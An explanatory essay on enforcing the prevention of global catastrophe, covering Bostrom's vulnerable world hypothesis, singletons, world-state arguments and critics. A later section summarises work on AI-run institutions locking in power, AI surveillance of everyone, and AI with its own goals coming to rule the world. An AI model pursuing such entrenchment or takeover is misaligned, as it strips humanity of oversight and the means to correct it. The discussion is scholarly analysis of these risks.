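# A single guardian or a balance of power: who should enforce the prevention of global catastrophe?

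## Why does preventing catastrophe seem to need an enforcer that nobody can resist?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a sizeable part of humanity or cripples the world economy for years. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the standard examples. Some of these events could begin with a decision by one government or a few people in a laboratory. Preventing them is therefore a political problem as well as a technical one, because somebody has to be able to stop those people in time. Nobody can reliably do so at present, since states police their own territory imperfectly and no authority stands above them. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being one, but any of its five permanent members can veto its resolutions.

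Preventing catastrophe seems to require a single enforcer too strong for anyone to defy. But an enforcer that can stop the strongest state from starting a war can also stop it from holding an election. People have usually kept their freedom where power was divided and rulers had rivals, so protecting liberty seems to require several powers instead of one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known modern argument for stronger enforcement comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

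Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he got the American government to shut down the physics departments, the displaced physicists would speculate about the reason, some would guess right, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate glass and batteries, using paid informants, police raids on homes and execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom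 calls that the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

The hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition, his description of the present world, has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crime by individuals or small groups virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination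 problems, especially when states think their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act from self-interest, and a very few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which such a world could come to grief.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would prevent the disaster |
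|---|---|---|---|
| Too-easy destruction (Type-1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing everywhere, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Rewarded first strikes (Type-2a) | A few powerful actors have reason to use devastating force | A nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to reply | Global governance |
| Harm by many small actors (Type-2b) | Many slightly damaging acts add up | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, with intensive policing only where the acts are hard to observe |
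| Unforeseen side effects (Type-0) | Everyone agrees to go ahead, and everyone is wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that less careful actors do not follow |

Whether a weapon makes destruction too easy depends on how easy it is to build and how much damage each use does, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A small nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort to make would qualify if a single release killed billions.

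Leaders don't have to be mad to start a nuclear war if striking first gives them a large enough advantage. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to strike back, partly because neither expected to be able to sink all of the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, warheads are so fragile that one explosion destroys many, and nobody can detect missile launches. Whoever fired first in that world would survive more or less intact, and either side's fear that the other would strike first could be enough to start a war.

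When the threat comes from many small actors, the danger depends on how small a gain would tempt people. Suppose a private act saves each person who does it some fraction of their annual income, but civilization fails if half the world does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If humanity became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2%, that would help only in the narrow range of cases where the saving falls between the old threshold and the new one.

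Side effects can be hard to predict. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. In 1942, Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they happened to be right.

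### Policing, governance, or both

Bostrom considers the gentler remedies first. Halting technology would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous research relative to protective research. Censorship fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for a material as common as glass. Deterrence, the threat of a penalty greater than the expected gain, works only on people who mind the penalty enough, and those in the "apocalyptic residual" do not.

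The only remaining remedy for too-easy destruction is preventive policing of a kind no state has ever practised. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious movements, and officers check the feed and send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, or less than 1% of world output.

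Domestic policing does little to prevent war when striking first brings an advantage. A government that controls everything inside its borders can still attack its neighbour, and may be better at it because, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's powers to tax and conscript. The remedy for this problem is an authority over states. It could order all of them to dismantle the weapon that gives this advantage, inspect as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case of breakout, which is a secret or sudden attempt by one party to acquire what the ban forbids.

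Some dangers need both capacities. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its laboratories and its citizens almost perfectly, and a state that declined, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Somebody would have to make it comply. This is where the irresistible enforcer enters the argument: governance of this sort has to work on the strongest states, in the matters they care about most, when they have powerful reasons to refuse. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower could do the job as well as a treaty organization. (He has a separate term, "singleton", for a world with one supreme decision-maker.)

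Waiting until a black ball is in sight is risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might be only hours or days. Even a visible danger may not prompt enough action, since decades of open nuclear danger have produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving it idle. He concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not say whether the protection is worth the risk.

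### One person in a million, and one year in a hundred

How reliable the policing must be depends on how much damage each person it misses could do. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. In a world of eight billion, that rate gives 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80, and police who stopped 99.9% would miss eight. Civilization might survive eight attacks that each destroyed a city, but it would not survive a single attack that killed everybody. The 8,000 would also be spread across many countries, with about five in a country of five million, so one lax state could undo the efforts of the rest.

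The figure is a guess, and it counts people who would be willing if the means were easy, few of whom have relevant skills today. Still, shrinking the group would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the next technology will be, so devastation might take one willing person, or ten, or a thousand. Bostrom treats the number needed as about equally likely to fall within each tenfold step. Halving the group prevents devastation only if that number lies between the new size and the old. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so if the possibilities span three to six such steps, halving the group removes 5 to 10% of the risk, the same range Bostrom gives.

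The demand becomes harder to meet over time. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance over a century is 63%. With *p* at 0.1%, it is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. An arrangement that only holds the danger steady will therefore eventually fail, however small the yearly chance. But if the danger starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is only about 18%.

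Nobody knows the yearly risk of catastrophe. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than even odds of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War, but he also cites scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was low throughout. The risk from an enforcer also accumulates over time. A world authority with a 1% chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control has a 63% chance of doing so within a century.

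### Hobbes's sword and Locke's lions

The debate over such an enforcer is much older than nuclear weapons. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", because where no common power punishes those who break agreements, everyone may rightly rely on their own strength. He saw kingdoms in the same position, subduing or weakening their neighbours out of fear. He thought a small alliance gave no security, since a slight addition to the other side could decide the contest, and that a union formed for one war would fall apart once the common enemy was gone. The only solution he saw was for everyone to confer all their power on one man or one assembly. Hobbes was explaining why people found states, and he did not call in that chapter for a sovereign over kingdoms, but that is a natural next step once states can destroy one another within hours.

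Later in the same century, John Locke agreed that people need a common judge with the power to enforce its judgments, but he objected to leaving the enforcer outside the law. Subjects of an absolute ruler have no judge to appeal to against him, so toward him they are still in the lawless condition they had hoped to leave, except that he now has an army and they may not defend themselves. Locke wrote that nobody is so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes and then think it safe to be eaten by lions. His remedy was to have a collective body make the laws and to put everyone under them, including rulers.

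That remedy is hard to apply to the whole world. If some outside party can hold the enforcer to its charter, then somebody can resist the enforcer. If nobody can, nothing backs the charter, and Hobbes's complaint applies to the enforcer itself. Dividing power within the enforcer may solve this, but whether it works is a large part of the dispute. Immanuel Kant, for one, expected a world state to end in despotism. The subjects of a bad king can flee to another country or point to one that does better, but under a world government there would be no other country. Bostrom grants that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds failures that need no tyrant: a world government might decay, lead civilization to destroy itself, or forbid anyone to settle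 space.

### What counts as free, and what counts as stable

How much liberty an enforcer takes away depends on what liberty means. On one view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates a rival view with two old examples. A kindly master leaves his slaves alone, though he could whip them whenever he liked. A distant empire neglects a colony that it could tax without limit. Neither interferes much, yet most people hesitate to call the slaves or the colonists free. The philosopher Philip Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means that people are free when nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis".

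Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that non-domination is only a roundabout name for *secure* non-interference. Republicans answer that making a master kinder and reducing his power can both bring security, but only reducing his power makes anyone freer. The difference matters in practice for a world enforcer. One that upheld only a catastrophe floor, a short list of prohibitions such as a ban on weapons able to end civilization, would hardly ever interfere with anyone. It would still dominate everybody if its restraint depended on its own good will. Conversely, a society could regulate daily life in minute detail under fixed, public rules, which would leave its members undominated but with hardly any choices. Freedom from domination and freedom from interference both seem worth having.

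Power can be strong without being arbitrary. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but he answers to her, so he does not dominate her. An enforcer might control humanity's most dangerous capabilities on similar terms. But Andrea gets her keys back the next day if she still wants them, and humanity would need some assurance that an enforcer nobody can resist would also give back control.

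"Stable" has two meanings as well. Bostrom calls the world stabilized against a vulnerability when that vulnerability no longer leads to catastrophe. In ordinary speech, a stable order is one that lasts, which is not a merit in itself, since a world tyranny might last too. The system of sovereign states has lasted through two world wars but prevented neither. Hobbes's wartime alliance, by contrast, may ward off the enemy and then dissolve. An order has to keep preventing catastrophe for as long as the danger remains, which could be forever if no defence is ever possible.

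Four arrangements try to meet these demands. A single guardian would be a state, an alliance or an AI strong enough to stop any actor from causing a global catastrophe. A balance of power relies on rivals who deter one another, so that none can dominate the rest. In a coalition under mutual inspection, members check and restrain one another with no authority above them, an order that the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls "negarchy". A bound AI would have overwhelming power but be allowed to use it only to prevent global catastrophe.

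### Is the world vulnerable?

This argument rests on a premise that Bostrom leaves open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson was more doubtful in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, poisons or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often warn. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the heavy weapons need large support teams.

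These are good reasons to doubt that a steady slide towards easy nukes is under way, but they are weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1938, and Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, tells Leahy's story to show how absurd a real danger can look beforehand. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would know nothing of fire until they learned enough chemistry to make a spark and a little oxygen, after which anyone might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example weakens the argument that anything so easy would have happened by now. Chance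 produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand the principles know which ones to try.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology that would make ruin almost inevitable is extremely unlikely ever to come within reach, even with governance as weak as it is now. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. He doubts that anyone can test them in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies and because a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is far less dangerous in a town with fire engines and building codes. He suspects that people's views on the matter depend a good deal on whether they trained as economists or as physicists.

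Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that hard cases make bad law, and that extreme but unlikely stories can support less government as easily as more. As a crude model, let *p* be the chance that an enforcer averts a devastation that would otherwise happen, and *q* the chance that it becomes a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the enforcer is worth having only when *p* is larger than *q*, and nobody has measured either. The two may not be independent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that oppression creates apocalyptic people, so heavy policing could enlarge the group it exists to stop. (Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father.) He relies on fiction and the literature on totalitarianism and offers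 no measurements. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, even doubling the group would raise the risk only modestly, though a large increase could raise it substantially.

Ćirković would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance and avoid the black balls. That would help, although a good map would also help anyone who wants to find one. Nielsen looks for surveillance that could detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, and is encouraged that few people have ever tried to design it. Bostrom has a similar idea, a system that cannot operate unless several independent parties give permission, but neither he nor Nielsen has a working design.

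The hypothesis may be only partly true. If destruction never becomes easy for individuals, the case for watching everyone fails. If it becomes easy in one field, such as biology, narrower measures would cover much of the danger, such as limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored firms and requiring background checks in certain laboratories. The doubts raised by Hanson, Kelly and Sandberg don't address the danger from powerful states. Large organizations already run nuclear arsenals, and a change in sensors or missiles could make striking first look safe even if no technology ever lets a lone fanatic cause mass destruction. An enforcer against that danger would have to watch a handful of governments instead of eight billion people, but it would still need the power to overrule the strongest of those governments.

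## What would a single guardian be, and could it keep its position?

A world government is the most familiar form an irresistible enforcer could take, but there are others. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

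A single guardian needs the power to protect its own position more than the power to control matters such as taxation. It could prevent a nuclear war without setting the world's tax rates, but if a rival could overthrow it, it could stop only actors weaker than that rival. The extent of its control matters too. Bostrom would not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

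The agency could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Dante wanted a universal monarch because a ruler who possessed everything would have nothing left to covet. The agency could also be a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart, or a moral code whose followers favour one another over everyone else. While such a code has few followers, outsiders lose little by ignoring it. Once it has many, and they can tell who complies, outsiders run short of partners and have good reason to join, until everybody follows the code. It would make a poor guardian against the apocalyptic residual, though, because people willing to destroy civilization are unlikely to be deterred by losing partners.

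A singleton could contain as many people pursuing their own goals as a liberal democracy does, and they or their representatives could decide what it did. It might also be a machine that only guaranteed security, so that its subjects hardly noticed it. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and power-hungry as a large bureaucracy.

All these forms could solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to. In an arms race, each side may build a weapon it would prefer nobody had, for fear that the others will build it. A singleton could forbid all of them to build it. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonize space that uses up the resources there, competition that pushes human evolution in grim directions, and the danger that one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.

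### A monopoly of the decisive weapons

The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence within its territory. The political scientist Alexander Wendt applies this definition to the planet. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, gives a world state four features:

- **Monopoly of force.** Those who control organized violence act as a team and never independently of one another.
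- **Legitimacy.** The state's subjects regard its power as rightful, which excludes a gang that rules by coercion alone.
- **Sovereignty.** It has the exclusive right to enforce the law.
- **Corporate agency.** Its members see themselves as a "we" and can act consistently as one agent.

Such a state could be quite loose. Countries could keep their cultures, economies, local politics and even their armies, and the world state might subcontract enforcement to those armies. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the globe. In a 2015 talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, he offered a slogan for the essential part: no violence by nations without authorization from the United Nations.

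In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the international relations scholar Campbell Craig argues that a world state would have to take possession of all nuclear weapons and be strong enough to stop anyone from building more. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, a world government without that monopoly could acquiesce, which would show that its laws do not bind a nuclear power, or it could fight the kind of war it exists to prevent. Craig expects such a dispute to arise eventually and to end in war, the collapse of the government, or both. The European Union has a milder version of the problem. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Craig observed that it had been powerless to stop Britain, then a member, from taking part in the Iraq war.

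The argument is strongest against an authority that tries to enforce a wide range of laws. One that enforced only a few rules that the nuclear powers wanted would have fewer occasions to fight them, but it would still need the power to stop any of them from breaking those rules. Wendt's national armies are therefore compatible with a single guardian only if they give up their nuclear weapons. An army that kept them could take its country out of the system and dare the others to respond.

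The same reasoning helps explain why no world state exists. By 1960 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, had concluded that only a world state could reliably end the nuclear danger. He also saw that neither superpower would submit to one it did not control. Both had already resisted international control of atomic energy in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed. The remaining options were for one side to disarm alone or to conquer the other, and Morgenthau thought it better to carry on without a world state.

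### Why some scholars expect it anyway

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations, and he extrapolates this trend to a single order. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, while widespread cryptography might make a centralized one harder to create. A disaster could build support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

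Wendt goes further and calls a world state inevitable. As a constructivist, he thinks shared ideas do much to determine how states behave. His argument combines the growing destructiveness of war with what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as subjects with rights, as individuals and as members of groups, and they will fight for that acceptance. Wendt traces the consequences through five stages.

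In Wendt's account, states at first grant one another no rights. The strong conquer the weak, but conquered peoples whose rulers do not recognize them eventually try to break away. Equally strong states exhaust each other until they accept each other's sovereignty. This creates a society of states that still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, people become less willing to die in those wars, and states learn to settle disputes peacefully. Peaceful states still have no protection against an aggressor, so they promise to defend one another. But each keeps the right to leave, rearm and attack. Recognition that depends on another's goodwill is insecure, so Wendt concludes that people will keep struggling for recognition until a world state can enforce it.

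Great powers have the least to gain from this last step, but Wendt expects them to take it once destructive weapons have spread to weaker states and groups and smaller states have federated to balance the great powers. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his theory doesn't depend on the date.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, survey a broader range of predictions. Their "world system of governance" is a set of global institutions that would make war between states much rarer, settle disputes with an authority that states accept, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a voluntary union or a centralized state, and they describe a way it could arise under each of the main schools of international relations.

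Realists think that states compete for power and security because no higher authority governs them. After 1945, some realists decided that this competition could not safely continue. James Burnham, for example, wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with sole control of them. Wendt describes a constructivist route to a world state. Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, democracies to avoid fighting one another, and international institutions to last because they are easier to keep than to replace. Their model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled two materials that France and Germany would have needed to fight each other.

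Jebari and Adler care about the outcome because they want to know whether humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. At that rate, the chance over a thousand years would be 84%. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would lower this risk by ending wars and arms races between great powers. Such rivalry has led to reckless projects like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could make up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979.

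The philosopher David Thorstad had doubted that unity would help much. A world government would have to care about roughly 20 times as many people as the American government does, but he did not think this stronger incentive would reduce a high risk enough. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from removing the rivalry. That is plausible for dangers that rivalry causes, though they do not estimate how much the risk would fall. Removing rivalry would do less to reduce the danger from individuals. They consider terrorist attacks unlikely to threaten extinction, but Bostrom's hypothesis concerns future inventions that might change that. A union whose members kept their own nuclear arsenals would also meet their definition of a world system of governance but fail Craig's test. Much of their case for such a system is therefore not a case for a single guardian.

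### Fewer states, but how few?

The number of independent communities has fallen, although estimates of the decline vary. Wendt cites an estimate of 600,000 communities in 1000 BC and about 200 states today. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) describes a fall from tens of thousands of tribes and states to a few hundred over 5,000 years, interrupted by a rise in the past century.

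Counting states equally gives Tonga the same weight as China, so political scientists often use an "effective number" that gives large states more weight. The usual formula is 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is each state's share of the world's area or population. If one state had half the world's people and five others had a tenth each, the effective number would be 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* found that the effective number by population had fallen from about 1,000 to 15 over five millennia, halving roughly every 800 years. At that rate, getting from 15 to one would take over 3,000 years.

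In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok extend the decline in the number of states until a single world state remains, around the year 3700 when measured by area and 5000 when measured by population. Combining these trends with the growth of the largest states gives about 4600. They warn against treating these projections as predictions, because the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a century. *One World Government by 2150* gets a much earlier date from the size of the largest election ever held, which has doubled about every 30 years and reached 642 million voters in 2024. If that trend continued, everyone alive would vote in one election by about 2150.

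None of these curves establishes that the process ends with one state. An exponential decline, extended far enough, reaches half a state, so the real decline must level off somewhere, and we can't tell from past figures whether that will be at one state, two or fifteen. Wendt finds it implausible that consolidation would stop with two states balancing each other forever. But the last merger would differ from all the earlier ones. States have often united against an outside enemy, and the last two would have none. States have also grown by conquest, which nuclear weapons make suicidal. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* identifies another obstacle. Dominant states have grown ever larger relative to the whole system, but no existing state is large enough to succeed the United States in that role.

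Wendt concedes in the 2015 talk that such trends suggest a direction but don't prove the outcome is inevitable, so he rests his case on recognition. The recognition argument is hard to test. He counts both the long decline in the number of states and the increase after 1945 as evidence for the theory, because colonies that won independence had won recognition. He also cited the growing unity of Europe and the great powers' habit of seeking United Nations approval before using force. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN approval. The theory allows for setbacks, so these events don't refute it, but it's hard to think of anything in the next few decades that would. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little besides death is beyond the power of human free will. A constructivist in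 particular should expect states to be able to choose otherwise.

Wendt later added a moral argument. Democracy requires those in power to answer to the people they affect, yet a sovereign state can kill foreigners without answering to them. He expects this contradiction to push a world of democracies towards a common state. But not all states are democracies yet, and societies have lived with worse contradictions for centuries.

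Jebari and Adler's timing is open to similar doubts. They expect a world system of governance within a few centuries, if one emerges at all, partly because international institutions have multiplied and trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But trade had also grown for decades before the First World War. They acknowledge the objections of the realist John Mearsheimer, who holds that institutions serve the states that dominate them and that oceans prevent any army from controlling the whole world. They rightly reply that modern fleets, drones and satellites make the oceans less of a barrier, but they leave other liberals to answer his objection about institutions.

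### What could remove it?

Wendt thinks a world state could prevent secession, but not forever by force alone, because an empire that refused to recognize its subjects would eventually break up. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could probably keep its position for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

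Their claim is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. They make the large assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals, and wants to stay in power. The argument therefore begins after somebody has persuaded or forced the nuclear powers to give way, which is the problem Morgenthau could not solve. They then examine what has brought down governments in the past.

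Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, even without AI, because there would be no foreign countries.

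Leaders also die, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, and an institution could protect them from accidents and assassins by storing copies in many places. Human rulers might gain little from not aging. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most of them lose power for other reasons first.

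Revolt is the more serious danger, and it takes two forms. In the first, as in many coups, soldiers or police turn against the government or stand aside while others overthrow it. A government whose army, police and power stations ran on loyal machines would not depend on them. In the second, the revolt succeeds even though the security forces stay loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a large enough advantage in force would prevent this, especially if the government could assign an AI to watch every person.

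That would have been unaffordable when they wrote. They put the rent of hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. That comes to $88,000 a year for each person watched, or some $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Another decade at that rate would cut the annual cost per person to between $300 and $15,000, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer as well. They also doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its control.

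If they are right, Wendt's theory loses its main safeguard. In that theory, an unjust empire falls because its subjects can overthrow it, but an institution run by machines could ignore its subjects. It could also prevent revolution and still let people change the system by voting, but that choice would rest with the institution or with whoever set its goals.

New technology has often shifted power between groups with different values. Farming favoured hierarchy over the equality of small bands, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such advantages decide who wins only when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. A faction with almost no power would not overtake a dominant institution merely because an invention suited the faction's way of life. Bostrom's easy nukes would be an exception, and the institution would have to police such inventions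 as closely as any other civilization would.

They allow several exceptions. Humanity might meet a stronger alien civilization, though they expect any such meeting to be billions of years away. Usable resources will run out eventually. They are less sure that the machines would stay loyal than that the institution could defeat its enemies, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI chosen goals, or can be certain that those goals would never drift. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve this problem. If people keep building more capable systems without solving it, they think AI with its own goals could end up ruling the world. Their main doubt about the institution's defences is computer security, because when so much power depends on one centralized system, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would escape.

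## What would stop a single guardian from becoming a tyrant?

Machines loyal enough to keep a good guardian in power for millions of years could do the same for a bad one. A guardian might have bad aims from the start, or a person, faction, state or AI might capture it and use it for their own ends. Its subjects would then have to rely on protections inside the order, because nobody outside would be left to help them.

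### Losing the outside world

Foreign armies and foreign examples can check a bad government from outside. Bostrom observes that competitors may also overtake a failing state, some of its people may emigrate, and technology and science from abroad may reach it. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, and a whole civilization would go wrong at once.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, bases much of his case against world government on emigration. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and he objects that nobody could leave a world state. One ballot almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy, and few do. People who move to another country make a choice that takes effect, so they have good reason to study the country first. A world government would remove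 this "foot voting" and leave people with only the ballot, in a far bigger electorate. Americans who struggle to follow their own government's policies would help to decide policies for Africa and China.

Competition between states also helps people who don't emigrate. Governments that want investment and skilled workers can't tax and regulate without limit, and a country that finds a better policy gains an advantage, as Britain did in the 19th century and the Asian Tigers more recently. Somin thinks the arrival of democracy in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire its spread in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s.

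Emigration protects fewer people than this suggests. The most oppressive states stop their citizens from leaving, rich countries turn many applicants away, and only about 4% of the world's people live outside the country of their birth. Somin grants that a world government might open borders that nation states now close, though he wouldn't count on it. His argument is also strongest against a government that makes laws about everything. His example of stifled competition is a global minimum tax on companies, which has nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. A guardian that enforced only a short list of rules against catastrophe could leave some 200 countries with their own taxes, courts and borders. People could still leave a bad government for a better one, but they would have no escape from the guardian if it went beyond that list.

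Bostrom replies that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself. That would preserve the experiments and examples a civilization needs to notice its honest mistakes. It would protect much less against a malicious guardian, which could abolish any society whose success embarrassed it. A federal constitution might forbid that, but Somin points out that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. This is a particular risk with a guardian, because its main job would be dealing with crises.

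Somin uses the same 1% yearly risk to illustrate how the danger accumulates. At that rate, the chance of tyranny within a century is 63%, though he mistakenly gives 37%, which is the chance of escaping it. He thinks the true yearly risk could be substantially higher, because most people alive have little or no experience of stable democracy. He thinks the chance that a world government would become fully totalitarian within a century or two is well under half, but still too high for a disaster of that size.

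He would rather rely on cooperation among a few major powers and on voluntary agreements between states. His examples of such agreements include the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer. But every major power wanted to keep the ozone layer, so the protocol's success is weak evidence that an agreement could restrain a power that expected to win a war by breaking it.

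### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant thought that states, like people, ought in principle to leave their lawless condition and live under common laws, but in practice he recommended only a league of independent states. He warned in 1793 that a world state might lead to "the most fearful despotism". Two years later he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, until a "soulless despotism" decays into anarchy. Critics have attributed this fear to his limited historical experience, since modern governments can run very large territories. Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant had a better reason that does not depend on slow communications.

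For Kant, a despot is a ruler who treats the public will as his own private will. Kant thought every state faces this danger, because people need a master to stop them from abusing their freedom, and the master is a human being with the same weakness. He separated the power to make laws from the power to carry them out, but he thought representatives could become corrupt too. He therefore relied on a public that argues openly about its rulers and so learns to recognize and oppose unjust laws. On Fang's reading, an ordinary state can improve this way over time, but this would be much harder for a world state, because it would have no competitors and its public would be too distant to watch it.

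Kant wrote that the danger of war was the only thing still moderating despotism. A king with hostile neighbours needs money for his army. That money comes from trade and industry, which in Kant's view cannot flourish without some freedom, and people with that much freedom can educate themselves and press for more. The ruler of a world state would face no danger of war, so he would not need his subjects to be free.

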